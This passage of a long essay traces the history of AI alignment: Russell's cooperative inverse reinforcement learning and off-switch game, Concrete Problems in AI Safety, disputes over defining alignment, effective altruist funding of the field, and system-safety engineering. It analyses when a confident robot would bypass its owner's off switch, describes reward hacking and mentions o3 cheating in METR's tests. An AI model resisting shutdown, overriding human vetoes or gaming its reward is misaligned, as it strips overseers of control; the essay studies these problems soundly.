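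Even sensible behaviour can be a poor lesson. Suppose the owner likes tea and coffee equally but keeps the coffee nearer the kettle. The robot sees coffee every day and may conclude that tea is worthless. Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley dealt with this by treating the situation as a game for two players, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Russell's lecture slides *AI: The Story So Far* outline how it works:

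1. The human and the robot both try to maximise the same quantity, which depends on the human's values.
2. The human knows those values. The robot begins with only a range of possibilities and a probability for each.
3. The human acts, and the robot revises its probabilities in the light of what it sees.
4. The robot chooses the action with the best expected result under its revised probabilities.

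The robot now has a reason to ask questions and to be careful while it is unsure. The human has a reason to teach, even if that means behaving less efficiently, for example by making tea one morning just to show the robot how. Russell summarises the approach in three principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and its best evidence is human behaviour.

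The game assumes that the human knows his or her own values. It also includes only one human, so it does not address how a robot should weigh the conflicting wishes of several people.

### The off switch

Russell's approach also addresses the problem that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch. Soares and colleagues had tried adjusting the utility of being switched off. Russell instead proposed making the machine uncertain about its objective.

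Suppose a household robot is considering a plan, such as throwing out a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner would welcome this, which would be worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that the papers are precious, which would make it worth −20. The robot has three options:

- *Act at once.* The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- *Abandon the plan.* The value is 0.
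- *Propose the plan and let the owner veto it.* If the owner knows which case is true, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one stops. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the owner has information the robot lacks, and a veto from someone well informed is useful evidence of what to avoid. More generally, as long as the human always judges correctly, letting the human decide is never worse for the robot than acting or giving up, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good.

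The argument weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, asking is worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. With one mistake in ten, asking is still worth 4.6. If the owner is wrong half the time, it is worth −1, and the robot would do better to drop the plan without asking.

A confident robot is more worrying. The table keeps the same payoffs but varies how sure the robot is that the plan is good.

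| Robot's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an owner who never errs | Owner's error rate above which asking is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the first row, a robot with a very unreliable owner harmlessly gives up the plan. In the other two, the robot goes ahead without permission. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will tolerate an owner who errs once in a hundred times, but it has a reason to bypass the switch if the owner errs once in thirty. The robot's calculation is the same whether or not its confidence is justified. If its designers left the true human values out of the possibilities it considers, it may become nearly certain of something false and treat the owner's frantic attempts to stop it as mistakes.

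This matters most for the superintelligent machines Russell was worried about. They might propose plans that nobody can follow, so people would make errors more often just as the machines became more confident. Arbital lists a related open problem called "fully updated deference", in which a system that has learned everything it can from people no longer gains anything by deferring to them. Uncertainty about the objective therefore gives a machine a reason to accept correction only while people know something relevant that the machine does not.

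### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Russell still mentioned "species-ending problems" when he explained why his research mattered. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, left extinction out of the case almost entirely. The six of them worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a poorly designed machine learning system, and they acknowledged the public discussion of superintelligence. In their view people did not need such extreme scenarios to discuss accidents, and using them could lead to speculation that lacked precision. They offered five problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

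- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- *Reward hacking.* The robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- *Scalable oversight.* It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask a person about every object.
- *Safe exploration.* It may try out different ways of mopping, but it must not try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
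- *Distributional shift.* Habits it learned in offices turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise because the designer chose the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer can judge the robot's behaviour but can't practically do so often. In the other two cases, the objective may be good, but the robot causes harm through what it does while learning or what it has failed to learn.

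The vase shows why these problems are hard. A designer can subtract points for breaking vases, but can't list everything else a robot might break. Amodei and colleagues considered subtracting points for any change to the surroundings, but a robot with that penalty would also try to stop people from changing things. It might be better to compare the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause damage, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

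They also considered penalising the robot for having influence, so that it would not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not intend to spill any. The best-known measure of an agent's influence counts how many distinguishable outcomes it can bring about. An agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes scores very low on this measure, because it can bring about only two outcomes.

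"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed problems that both people who feared extinction and people who built factory robots could work on. The two groups overlapped from the start. Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy assess the 2015 grant applications, and his co-author Paul Christiano had led one of the winning projects. The paper openly predicted that the problems would become more important as AI grew more capable. Safety engineers later objected that it neglected the methods of their discipline.

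The recasting makes it hard to measure how much the fear of extinction influenced computer science. Six years after MIRI's agenda on superintelligence, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. One reason they give is that most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, and researchers prefer to explain it in terms of those. A search for papers that mention extinction would therefore miss some that the fear of extinction inspired. Critch and Krueger also warn that working on the smaller problems could give people a false sense of security if a technique works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones.

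Value alignment remained a minority interest among machine learning safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute (2019) reported on a workshop where 5 of the 35 accepted papers concerned value alignment or long-term safety. Fourteen were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a system misclassify them, and two were about fairness. The organisers noted that submissions on adversarial examples had skewed the selection, and one workshop can't represent a whole field.

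### Roff's objection

After returning from a conference on beneficial AI in January 2017, the political theorist Heather Roff published a complaint on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Russell had written about the values of the human race, but when Roff asked people in the AI community what they meant by a value-aligned AI, they typically said one aligned with "the user's values". She thought these were really preferences, and that satisfying one person's preferences could be bad for everybody else. Roff already knew the field, having led the 2015 project on human control of weapons.

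Roff imagined an app designed to be its user's best friend. If it learned that the user was stressed, it might cancel meetings that the user needed to attend. If the user hated other people, it might learn to act on that hatred. An AI that was good for people in general would sometimes have to refuse its user, which would require some grasp of rights and obligations. She added that choosing whose preferences a system includes is a political decision, and that disputes over biased algorithms in criminal sentencing, housing and hiring had already shown this.

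A reader replied that most people's preferences already include the well-being of others. A faithful model of what a normal person wants would therefore rule out robbing the pharmacy to collect a prescription quickly. This is a good answer for decent users, and it shows that aligning an AI with one person need not make it ruthless. But it doesn't address the misanthrope or conflicts between decent people, such as a landlord and a tenant who both want a fair outcome and disagree about what is fair.

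Roff's evidence was her own conversations, but others noticed something similar. Perry (2017), announcing *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop* for the Future of Life Institute, admitted that the discussion had so far been mainly among technical researchers. University courses now teach the point. In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Hu (2026) reviews alignment with a user's intentions, preferences and interests, and then points out that these leave out people other than the user.

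### One word for several problems

Christiano made the narrower meaning explicit in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where he defined an AI as aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition leaves competence and working out what is right as separate problems. An AI that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. By this standard, o3's cheating in METR's tests was worse than the apple buyer's mistake.

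Christiano wanted to isolate what he considered the most urgent part of the problem. A system that is trying to do what people want will usually help them correct its mistakes, whereas a system with other aims may resist. He admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise, since nobody knows exactly what it means for a machine to try to do something. A machine may not be trying to achieve its training objective, just as people don't generally try to have as many children as possible, even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

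Other alignment researchers objected that a well-meaning AI could still do enormous damage. It might give people more power than they had the moral judgement to use well, or persuade them with convincing but wrong arguments. They also found it hard to distinguish misunderstanding from misalignment. A robot that learns from its owner's behaviour using a bad theory of human error might end up with an objective very different from the owner's. Christiano's definition would apparently still count it as aligned, provided it was trying to serve the owner.

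Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital avoids this difficulty by being very broad. It covers the whole subject of how to develop advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano has objected that almost anyone can claim to be working on that, including people who study discrimination and people who make AI more capable. Yudkowsky's supporters answer that researchers should keep the final outcome in view, because a neat technical goal may turn out to be the wrong one. MIRI had dropped "value" to keep the subject broad, but within four years "alignment" had also acquired a narrow meaning.

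Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, found no single accepted definition of alignment but reported that Christiano's had gained some traction. In an undated funding note, *AI alignment topics*, Christiano used the term more loosely, for building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". In 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that his meaning could more specifically be called "intent alignment".

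People who were mainly worried about extinction needed their own term. Critch and Krueger used "existential safety" to separate the survival of humanity from the safety and ethics of present systems. They reasoned that present systems were too limited to threaten humanity, though solving today's problems might help later. Christiano likewise recommended "AI existential safety" for reducing the risk of existential catastrophe, and kept "alignment" for one technical problem that might contribute to it.

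Meanwhile, the word "alignment" was acquiring a commercial use. In November 2018 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described alignment as getting agents to behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They proposed to have users give feedback on an agent's behaviour, train a second model to predict that feedback, and use its predictions as the agent's reward. AI companies later trained chatbots to follow instructions in much this way and called the work alignment. Like Russell's robot, such a chatbot gets its objective from people. But the training pushes it towards a high predicted score, and does not require it to remain uncertain about what people want or to allow people to switch it off.

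Some members of the LessWrong community complained that teaching a chatbot to follow instructions just makes it a better product. But Christiano considered it alignment if the model already understood the instructions and did something else, and an improvement in capability if the model had to be taught to understand them.

*The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* lists six different problems that people call "the Alignment Problem", from preventing a takeover by AI to making AI good at the tasks people specify. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes two replacements. "Aimability" means that an AI does what its owner intends, and "goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. Training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably improves its aimability, which helps a customer who wants to run a scam as much as any other customer.

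## How effective altruist money and training built a field, 2015 to 2022

Few people took part in the arguments of the late 2010s over what "alignment" meant. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. These figures count only work on catastrophic risk, so they exclude engineers who certify braking software and researchers who audit welfare algorithms.

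Effective altruists set out to cause this growth and paid for much of it. They call this work field-building, which means expanding a research field through grants, courses, fellowships, forums and career advice.

### Holden Karnofsky changes his mind

Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, was at first sceptical. He had left a hedge fund to co-found GiveWell in 2007, and wrote on its blog in 2010 that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Open Philanthropy gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

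He explained why in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One objection was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an "agent" with goals of its own, when it might be a "tool". Google Maps plans routes better than people do, but it only displays the route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. If people could build very capable AI that worked this way, the paperclip story would be much less convincing.

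Readers on LessWrong gave two good replies. One was that a very capable tool would be most useful for plans too complicated for anyone to check, and people who followed such a plan blindly could do as much damage as an agent could. The other, from a systems administrator, was that tools tend to become agents anyway. Once a program answered a question reliably, he let it act on the answer so that he would no longer be interrupted. AI companies have since done much the same with chatbots.

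Karnofsky also doubted the institute's competence and took the lack of endorsements from relevant experts as a sign that they knew of strong counterarguments. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, conceded the point about past competence. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

Within three years Karnofsky had reversed his position. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) gives his reasons. After moving to San Francisco he met people who worked on AI, and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. He had expected machine learning researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*, but Russell agreed with its main concern, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. The Puerto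 Rico conference persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. Progress in deep learning also suggested to him that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might be unable to see how either worked.

He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. He had also come to believe that they expected to be able to argue for probabilities of at least 1 or 10 per cent, and did not usually rely on tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous stakes.

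Most of this seems reasonable, since silence from experts who have never considered a question is poor evidence about the answer. But part of the reasoning is circular. Karnofsky trusted the arguments about AI more because his opinion of effective altruists had risen, and it had risen largely because they were early to worry about AI.

Because of this change, Open Philanthropy, which had contributed to the 2015 grants, made AI risk a priority and began funding the growth of effective altruism itself. Karnofsky argued that one of the best things philanthropists can do is support the growth of communities that share their values, citing a history of the American conservative legal movement as an example.

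### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old, $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the funder instead proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, an organisation at the front of the research would probably have far more influence than one that worked only on risk.

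On the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties let readers take them into account but didn't make the judgement independent.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was mainly gaining approval as a safety organisation, since it had other sources of money. Seven months after the OpenAI grant, MIRI received $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

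Open Philanthropy said it would judge the grant partly by whether OpenAI behaved differently as a result, which is hard to establish because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without the grant. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days and she lost her seat, so a place on the board did not give effective altruists lasting control, whatever influence the partnership had brought earlier.

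### From student to alignment researcher

Most field-building work focused on people at the start of their careers. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues (2024) begin *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the risks of AI and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and officials think about AI.

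Real careers have followed much the same path. Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy has called itself since 2025, asked people whose work she considers important how they came to do it. The usual steps are these:

1. *A forum or a book.* The student comes across the argument on LessWrong, or someone hands over a book. Marius Hobbhahn received *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015.
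2. *A reading group.* At Harvard, seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to discuss existential risk before the university had a formal AI safety group. One student who joined the later group made most of his close friends there.
3. *Career advice.* Advisers at 80,000 Hours, or older members of the group, suggest what to study and whom to meet. Hobbhahn took degrees in computer science and machine learning to prepare for safety work.
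4. *A grant.* The Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists run, paid Hobbhahn in 2022 to do safety research alongside his doctorate.
5. *A fellowship.* MATS, a programme that Stanford students started in their spare time, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to take part in early 2023.
6. *A job.* Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Another student went from the Harvard group, through an internship at the non-profit Redwood Research, to OpenAI.

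The order varies, and chance meetings matter a lot. One student planned to spend three days in the San Francisco area but stayed six weeks to help teach a machine learning course, and left with the prospect of an internship. Bergal's team has funded campus groups, 80,000 Hours and MATS, so a single donor could support a student through most of this route.

Bergal justifies this spending by arguing that a researcher who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field roughly doubles their own lifetime contribution. *Now What*, a LessWrong post, calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. However, 80,000 Hours reports that most participants in one fellowship for organisers of student groups have gone on to do research instead.

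### A community with its own ways of producing knowledge

Ahmed and her colleagues started their study in 2022, when a lot of new money was arriving. They call the people who took this route the "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They analysed four places where the community forms its ideas and passes them on.

Newcomers first learn the community's vocabulary on **forums**, and **career advisers** then direct them to its jobs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that a professional job in alignment is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Applicants must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

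**Forecasting** estimates when dangerous AI will arrive, which helps people decide what to work on and how urgently. Ahmed has since argued, in *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, that the community sustains itself by reproducing this urgency.

Research papers often circulate as preprints or forum posts before journal review. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too slow. Many machine learning researchers outside the community also rely on preprints.

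Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on questions the community chooses. In September 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that these activities reinforce one another and link the community's moral convictions to its factual claims. Members then bring their ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

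This is a convincing description of how the community sustains itself. The study's main limit is that it does not examine other communities in comparable depth. Most academic fields have favourite venues, prizes and friendships, so without a comparison it is hard to know how unusual AI safety is. The study also can't determine how many members hold the beliefs it attributes to the community. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she often met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who said they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. She said some professors took Future Fund money to be released from teaching and regarded it as just another grant.

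She also said that forum users had advised one another to play down links with effective altruism. That is a good reason to ask researchers to disclose such links, whether or not their research is sound.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. They thought the field's mistakes included being too insular and relying too much on theoretical argument. They also disagreed more than the interviewer expected. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. But everyone invited already considered AI at least a possible existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available.

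### Comparison with bed nets and cultured meat

Effective altruists handled some of their causes differently. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares AI safety with the movement's work on tropical diseases and on cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. It combines three earlier studies, which included 177 interviews in total, with 40 new interviews.

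Treatments for tropical diseases already existed. Effective altruists paid to distribute more bed nets and deworming pills, and had little to do with the scientists who study the diseases. They still used their own judgement to set priorities. Specialists had coined "neglected tropical diseases" for illnesses that got less attention than malaria, HIV and tuberculosis, but an analyst writing for Giving What We Can counted those three as neglected too, because they were short of money compared with other diseases. Evidence could also prove the movement wrong. In 2012 Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of the value of deworming after others found serious errors in the figures behind it.

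Cultured meat was a risky cause to fund because the technology barely existed. One evaluator of animal charities thought competitive products might be 10 to 70 years away, whereas an advocacy group had projected a decade. The evaluator still recommended the cause, although it called its own cost-effectiveness estimate too speculative. Some scientists and founders in the industry welcomed the money but complained that effective altruists were dogmatic and lacked expertise.

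In AI safety, effective altruists had to create experts as well as fund them. A graduate student told researchers that the arguments for AI safety seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the philosophy of how much future people matter. A computer science professor said that he would lose his funding if he worked on the subject, and that perhaps a better person would do it anyway.

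Taillandier and colleagues argue that the case for spending on AI safety rested more on the high possible reward than on evidence that the work would succeed. This fits the weakness in tractability already apparent in 2013, and it means a mistake about AI safety could last much longer than the mistake about deworming.

The interviews also have limits. The original interviews on AI took place between 2016 and 2021 in a few English and Californian cities, and people who joined the field after ChatGPT may have had different reasons.

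### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

The best-known criticism from inside existential risk studies came in 2021 from Carla Zoe Cremer, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. *Democratising Risk* accepted that studying global catastrophes is vital, but argued that the field's methods were not yet adequate.

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope of transforming humanity through technology, an ethics that adds up welfare, and a strong form of longtermism. They objected that few people hold this combination of views, although the field claims to speak for humanity's future. The usual definition of existential risk includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, so applying it requires a view of what that potential is. Someone who thinks we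 should settle the galaxy might count a contented, permanently earthbound civilisation as a catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp recommended studying how humanity might die out separately from what kind of future it should want. They also wanted more democratic ways of deciding which risks are acceptable. People with very different ideals would like to prevent extinction, so this criticism is weaker against work on extinction itself than against researchers who use the size of an imagined future to decide how much to spend, or to justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance.

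Cremer then wrote on the effective altruists' forum that the paper's authors had lost friends and collaborators because of it. Some of the arguments were about whether publishing it would lead effective altruist funders to stop supporting them and their institutions. Fear of losing funding can discourage criticism even if no funder would withdraw it, especially in a field with so few other sources of money.

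### The FTX Future Fund and Anthropic

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched another large source of funding, the FTX Future Fund. William MacAskill, who had once encouraged him to earn money to give away, was an adviser. Its staff hoped to give at least $100 million in the first year, and by September the fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some grantees never received what the fund had promised, and others had to consider returning money that might belong to FTX's customers.

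Anthropic also had early connections to the movement. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it with other former OpenAI staff in 2021. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined that year, had taken the Giving What We Can pledge long before. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. In 2022 Bankman-Fried and his associates invested about $500 million. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, joined the company in 2025, and she told *WIRED* that year that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

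These ties do not mean that effective altruists control Anthropic, and most of its later money came from ordinary investors and large technology companies. But the ties make it harder to say what field-building achieved, because a graduate who takes a job at Anthropic may make its models safer but may also help it compete. Some of the specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field's support for leading AI companies had been a mistake because it had encouraged a race. Political opponents later used the same connections against AI safety as a whole.

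### Money and people by 2026

The field kept growing after FTX collapsed. The figures below cover different things and overlap in time, so they can't be added together.

| Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2023 | more than $270 million | Open Philanthropy's grants for AI research with a safety focus, according to Taillandier and colleagues |
| January 2024 to late 2025 | more than $205 million | Coefficient Giving's grants for "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer |
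| 2025 | more than $150 million | Grants by Bergal's team for training and recruitment, mostly concerning AI |

The first two rows suggest that annual spending rose from about $34 million to more than $100 million, if the categories are roughly comparable. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, reports that donors linked to effective altruism dominate the funding of AI safety, but not of global health or animal welfare. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible, but far from certain, that donations to AI safety would surge if Anthropic listed on the stock market. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though not necessarily to AI safety.

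The number of trainees is growing faster than the number of jobs. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that in 2026 about 2,000 people will complete AI safety fellowships in research and about 300 in other kinds of work. Together that is roughly twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. Yet organisations struggle to fill senior posts and to find people who can run the fellowships. One policy fellowship drew thousands of applications in one round, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it.

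### How much did field-building cause?

The most direct evidence comes from a 2023 survey by Bergal's team. The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included employees of AI companies, staff at policy organisations and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting answers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours and 11 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing.

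80,000 Hours cites this as evidence that field-building works, but describes the respondents as people in the AI safety field and puts the share at "over 60%". The passage also doesn't mention that 80,000 Hours was the second most common answer.

The survey's open-ended question is a strength, because respondents could just as easily have written "my partner" or "curiosity". But the sample includes only people who had entered this kind of work or seemed likely to. It leaves out students who attended the same groups and went into other careers, and any who found the groups off-putting. If most people interested in catastrophic risks pass through a campus group, many of those who enter the field will mention it even if it changed few careers.

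Memory is another difficulty, because people tend to tidy up the story of their careers, and these respondents were telling theirs to a funder that might support them later. Only seven named the FTX Future Fund. Its influence may have been small because it existed for less than a year, but in 2023 most people were probably reluctant to credit Bankman-Fried.

People can remember accurately what helped them without knowing what would have happened otherwise. One of Bergal's colleagues said that without the career grant and fellowship they received, they would probably still have found a way into AI governance, but more slowly. The co-director of MATS applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes before he found another way into the field. If rejected applicants often find another way in, the programmes that accept people deserve less credit for their careers.

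80,000 Hours tries to allow for people who would have joined the field anyway when it assesses BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. Suppose the course made people 10 per cent more likely to join, so that eleven joined for every ten who would have joined anyway. About 91 of the 1,000 would then have their jobs because of it. The number would be 500 if the course made people twice as likely to join, and about ten if it made them 1 per cent more likely. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. The total is also puzzling if the whole field had just over a thousand people in 2025. Either almost all of them had taken a BlueDot course, the field has grown very quickly since, or BlueDot uses a broader definition of a job in AI safety.

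Popular programmes could get better evidence by choosing at random among borderline applicants and checking several years later where those accepted and those rejected work. MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard, so it should have plenty of borderline applicants.

Progress in deep learning would have drawn some people into the field without effective altruist money or training. One researcher in Bergal's collection had believed since childhood that superintelligence would be dangerous, but assumed it would not arrive in his lifetime. He made friends in the Harvard group and became more worried as language models improved. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in the three years to 2025, according to Transformer, probably in large part because of public excitement after ChatGPT.

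The earlier growth is harder to explain in this way. Stephen McAleese, whose estimates 80,000 Hours uses, estimated that the field had about 400 people in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. It had therefore grown roughly tenfold from a few dozen people in 2017, compared with about threefold in the next three years. Deep learning was advancing before 2022 too, but David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Few funders outside effective altruism would have supported several hundred people to work on it.

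Effective altruist money therefore probably had a large effect on the field's early size, and a smaller one on how many people wanted to join after 2022. It may have had an even larger effect on what newcomers learned to call AI safety. Without it, the success of deep learning would still have led computer scientists to study unreliable and harmful systems. But more of them might have kept working on problems like adversarial examples, which took up far more of the 2019 safety workshop than value alignment did.

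## What engineers and researchers of social harm mean by safety

While effective altruists were building the alignment field, other researchers were studying the dangers of software already in use. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares three branches of AI research by the danger that most concerns each: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fairness in machine learning, and accidents for research on robots and vehicles that work alongside people. The researchers who studied inequity and accidents had their own ideas of safety, most of which they developed before ChatGPT appeared.

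### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the engines cut out too early. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain how this can happen when every part works. The software was meant to shut off the engines when sensors in the landing legs detected touchdown. The legs normally produced a false signal as they unfolded, but the software requirements left this out. The software registered a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

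Safety engineering goes back to military projects of the 1940s, according to *From Silos to Systems* (2024). Its traditional methods split a system into components, estimate how often each will fail, and add protections such as a spare. They would not have saved the lander, because no component failed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an approach called system safety for accidents of this kind. It uses four main terms:

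- *Loss.* Harm to anything the people involved value, such as lives, property or private information.
- *Hazard.* A state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Two aircraft flying too close together are a hazard even if they miss each other.
- *Safety constraint.* A condition the system must meet to prevent a hazard, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.
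- *Control structure.* The people, machines and organisations that enforce the constraints, drawn as loops of instructions and feedback. An air traffic controller instructs pilots and checks on radar that they have complied.

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* describes a disaster in which one such loop lacked feedback. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The man who should have closed them was asleep. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse, and no indicator light showed their position. Water flooded a car deck that had no dividers, and 193 people died. A sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its doors open, so the open doors were a hazard that led to a loss only under certain conditions.

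Leveson concludes that reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Reliability is the probability that something does what its specification requires. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while leaking poison. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the opposite example of aviation, where weather forecasts are often wrong but flying remains safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

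Dobbe, who studies AI systems at Delft, argues that the first *International AI Safety Report* confuses the two. Its glossary defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. He thinks nobody can call a model safe without knowing where people will use it. Very accurate facial recognition, for example, can help a government persecute a minority. He is right about many harms, but he undervalues work on the model itself. One model may end up in thousands of products, and if it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, it is less dangerous in nearly all of them.

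### How engineers look for hazards

Leveson's method of hazard analysis is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts first agree on the losses and hazards, then draw the control structure. For each instruction in it, they ask what would happen if nobody gave it when it was needed, if somebody gave it when it was harmful, if it came at the wrong time, or if it stopped too soon or lasted too long. Finally, they work out why each of these might happen and change the design accordingly.

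*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the same ideas to a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores. Some families lost their homes. A safe controller, human or automatic, needs a goal that includes safety constraints, the power to act, accurate information about the situation, and a model of how it works. The Dutch authorities had plenty of power to act, but they relied on illegitimate data such as ethnicity, they had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and nothing in the system prevented false accusations.

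A better test of the method is whether it finds hazards before a disaster, since finding a missing constraint afterwards is easy. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the dangerous scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. But they are describing their own method, and the handbook gives few details of the comparisons.

STPA also leaves open whose losses count. The handbook allows any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, but says that the list may come from management, regulations or customers. A Dutch family on benefits would have had to rely on someone else to list the loss of its home.

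### Raji and Dobbe revisit *Concrete Problems*

Amodei and his colleagues illustrated their five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper first presented in 2020, compared three of the problems with real cases.

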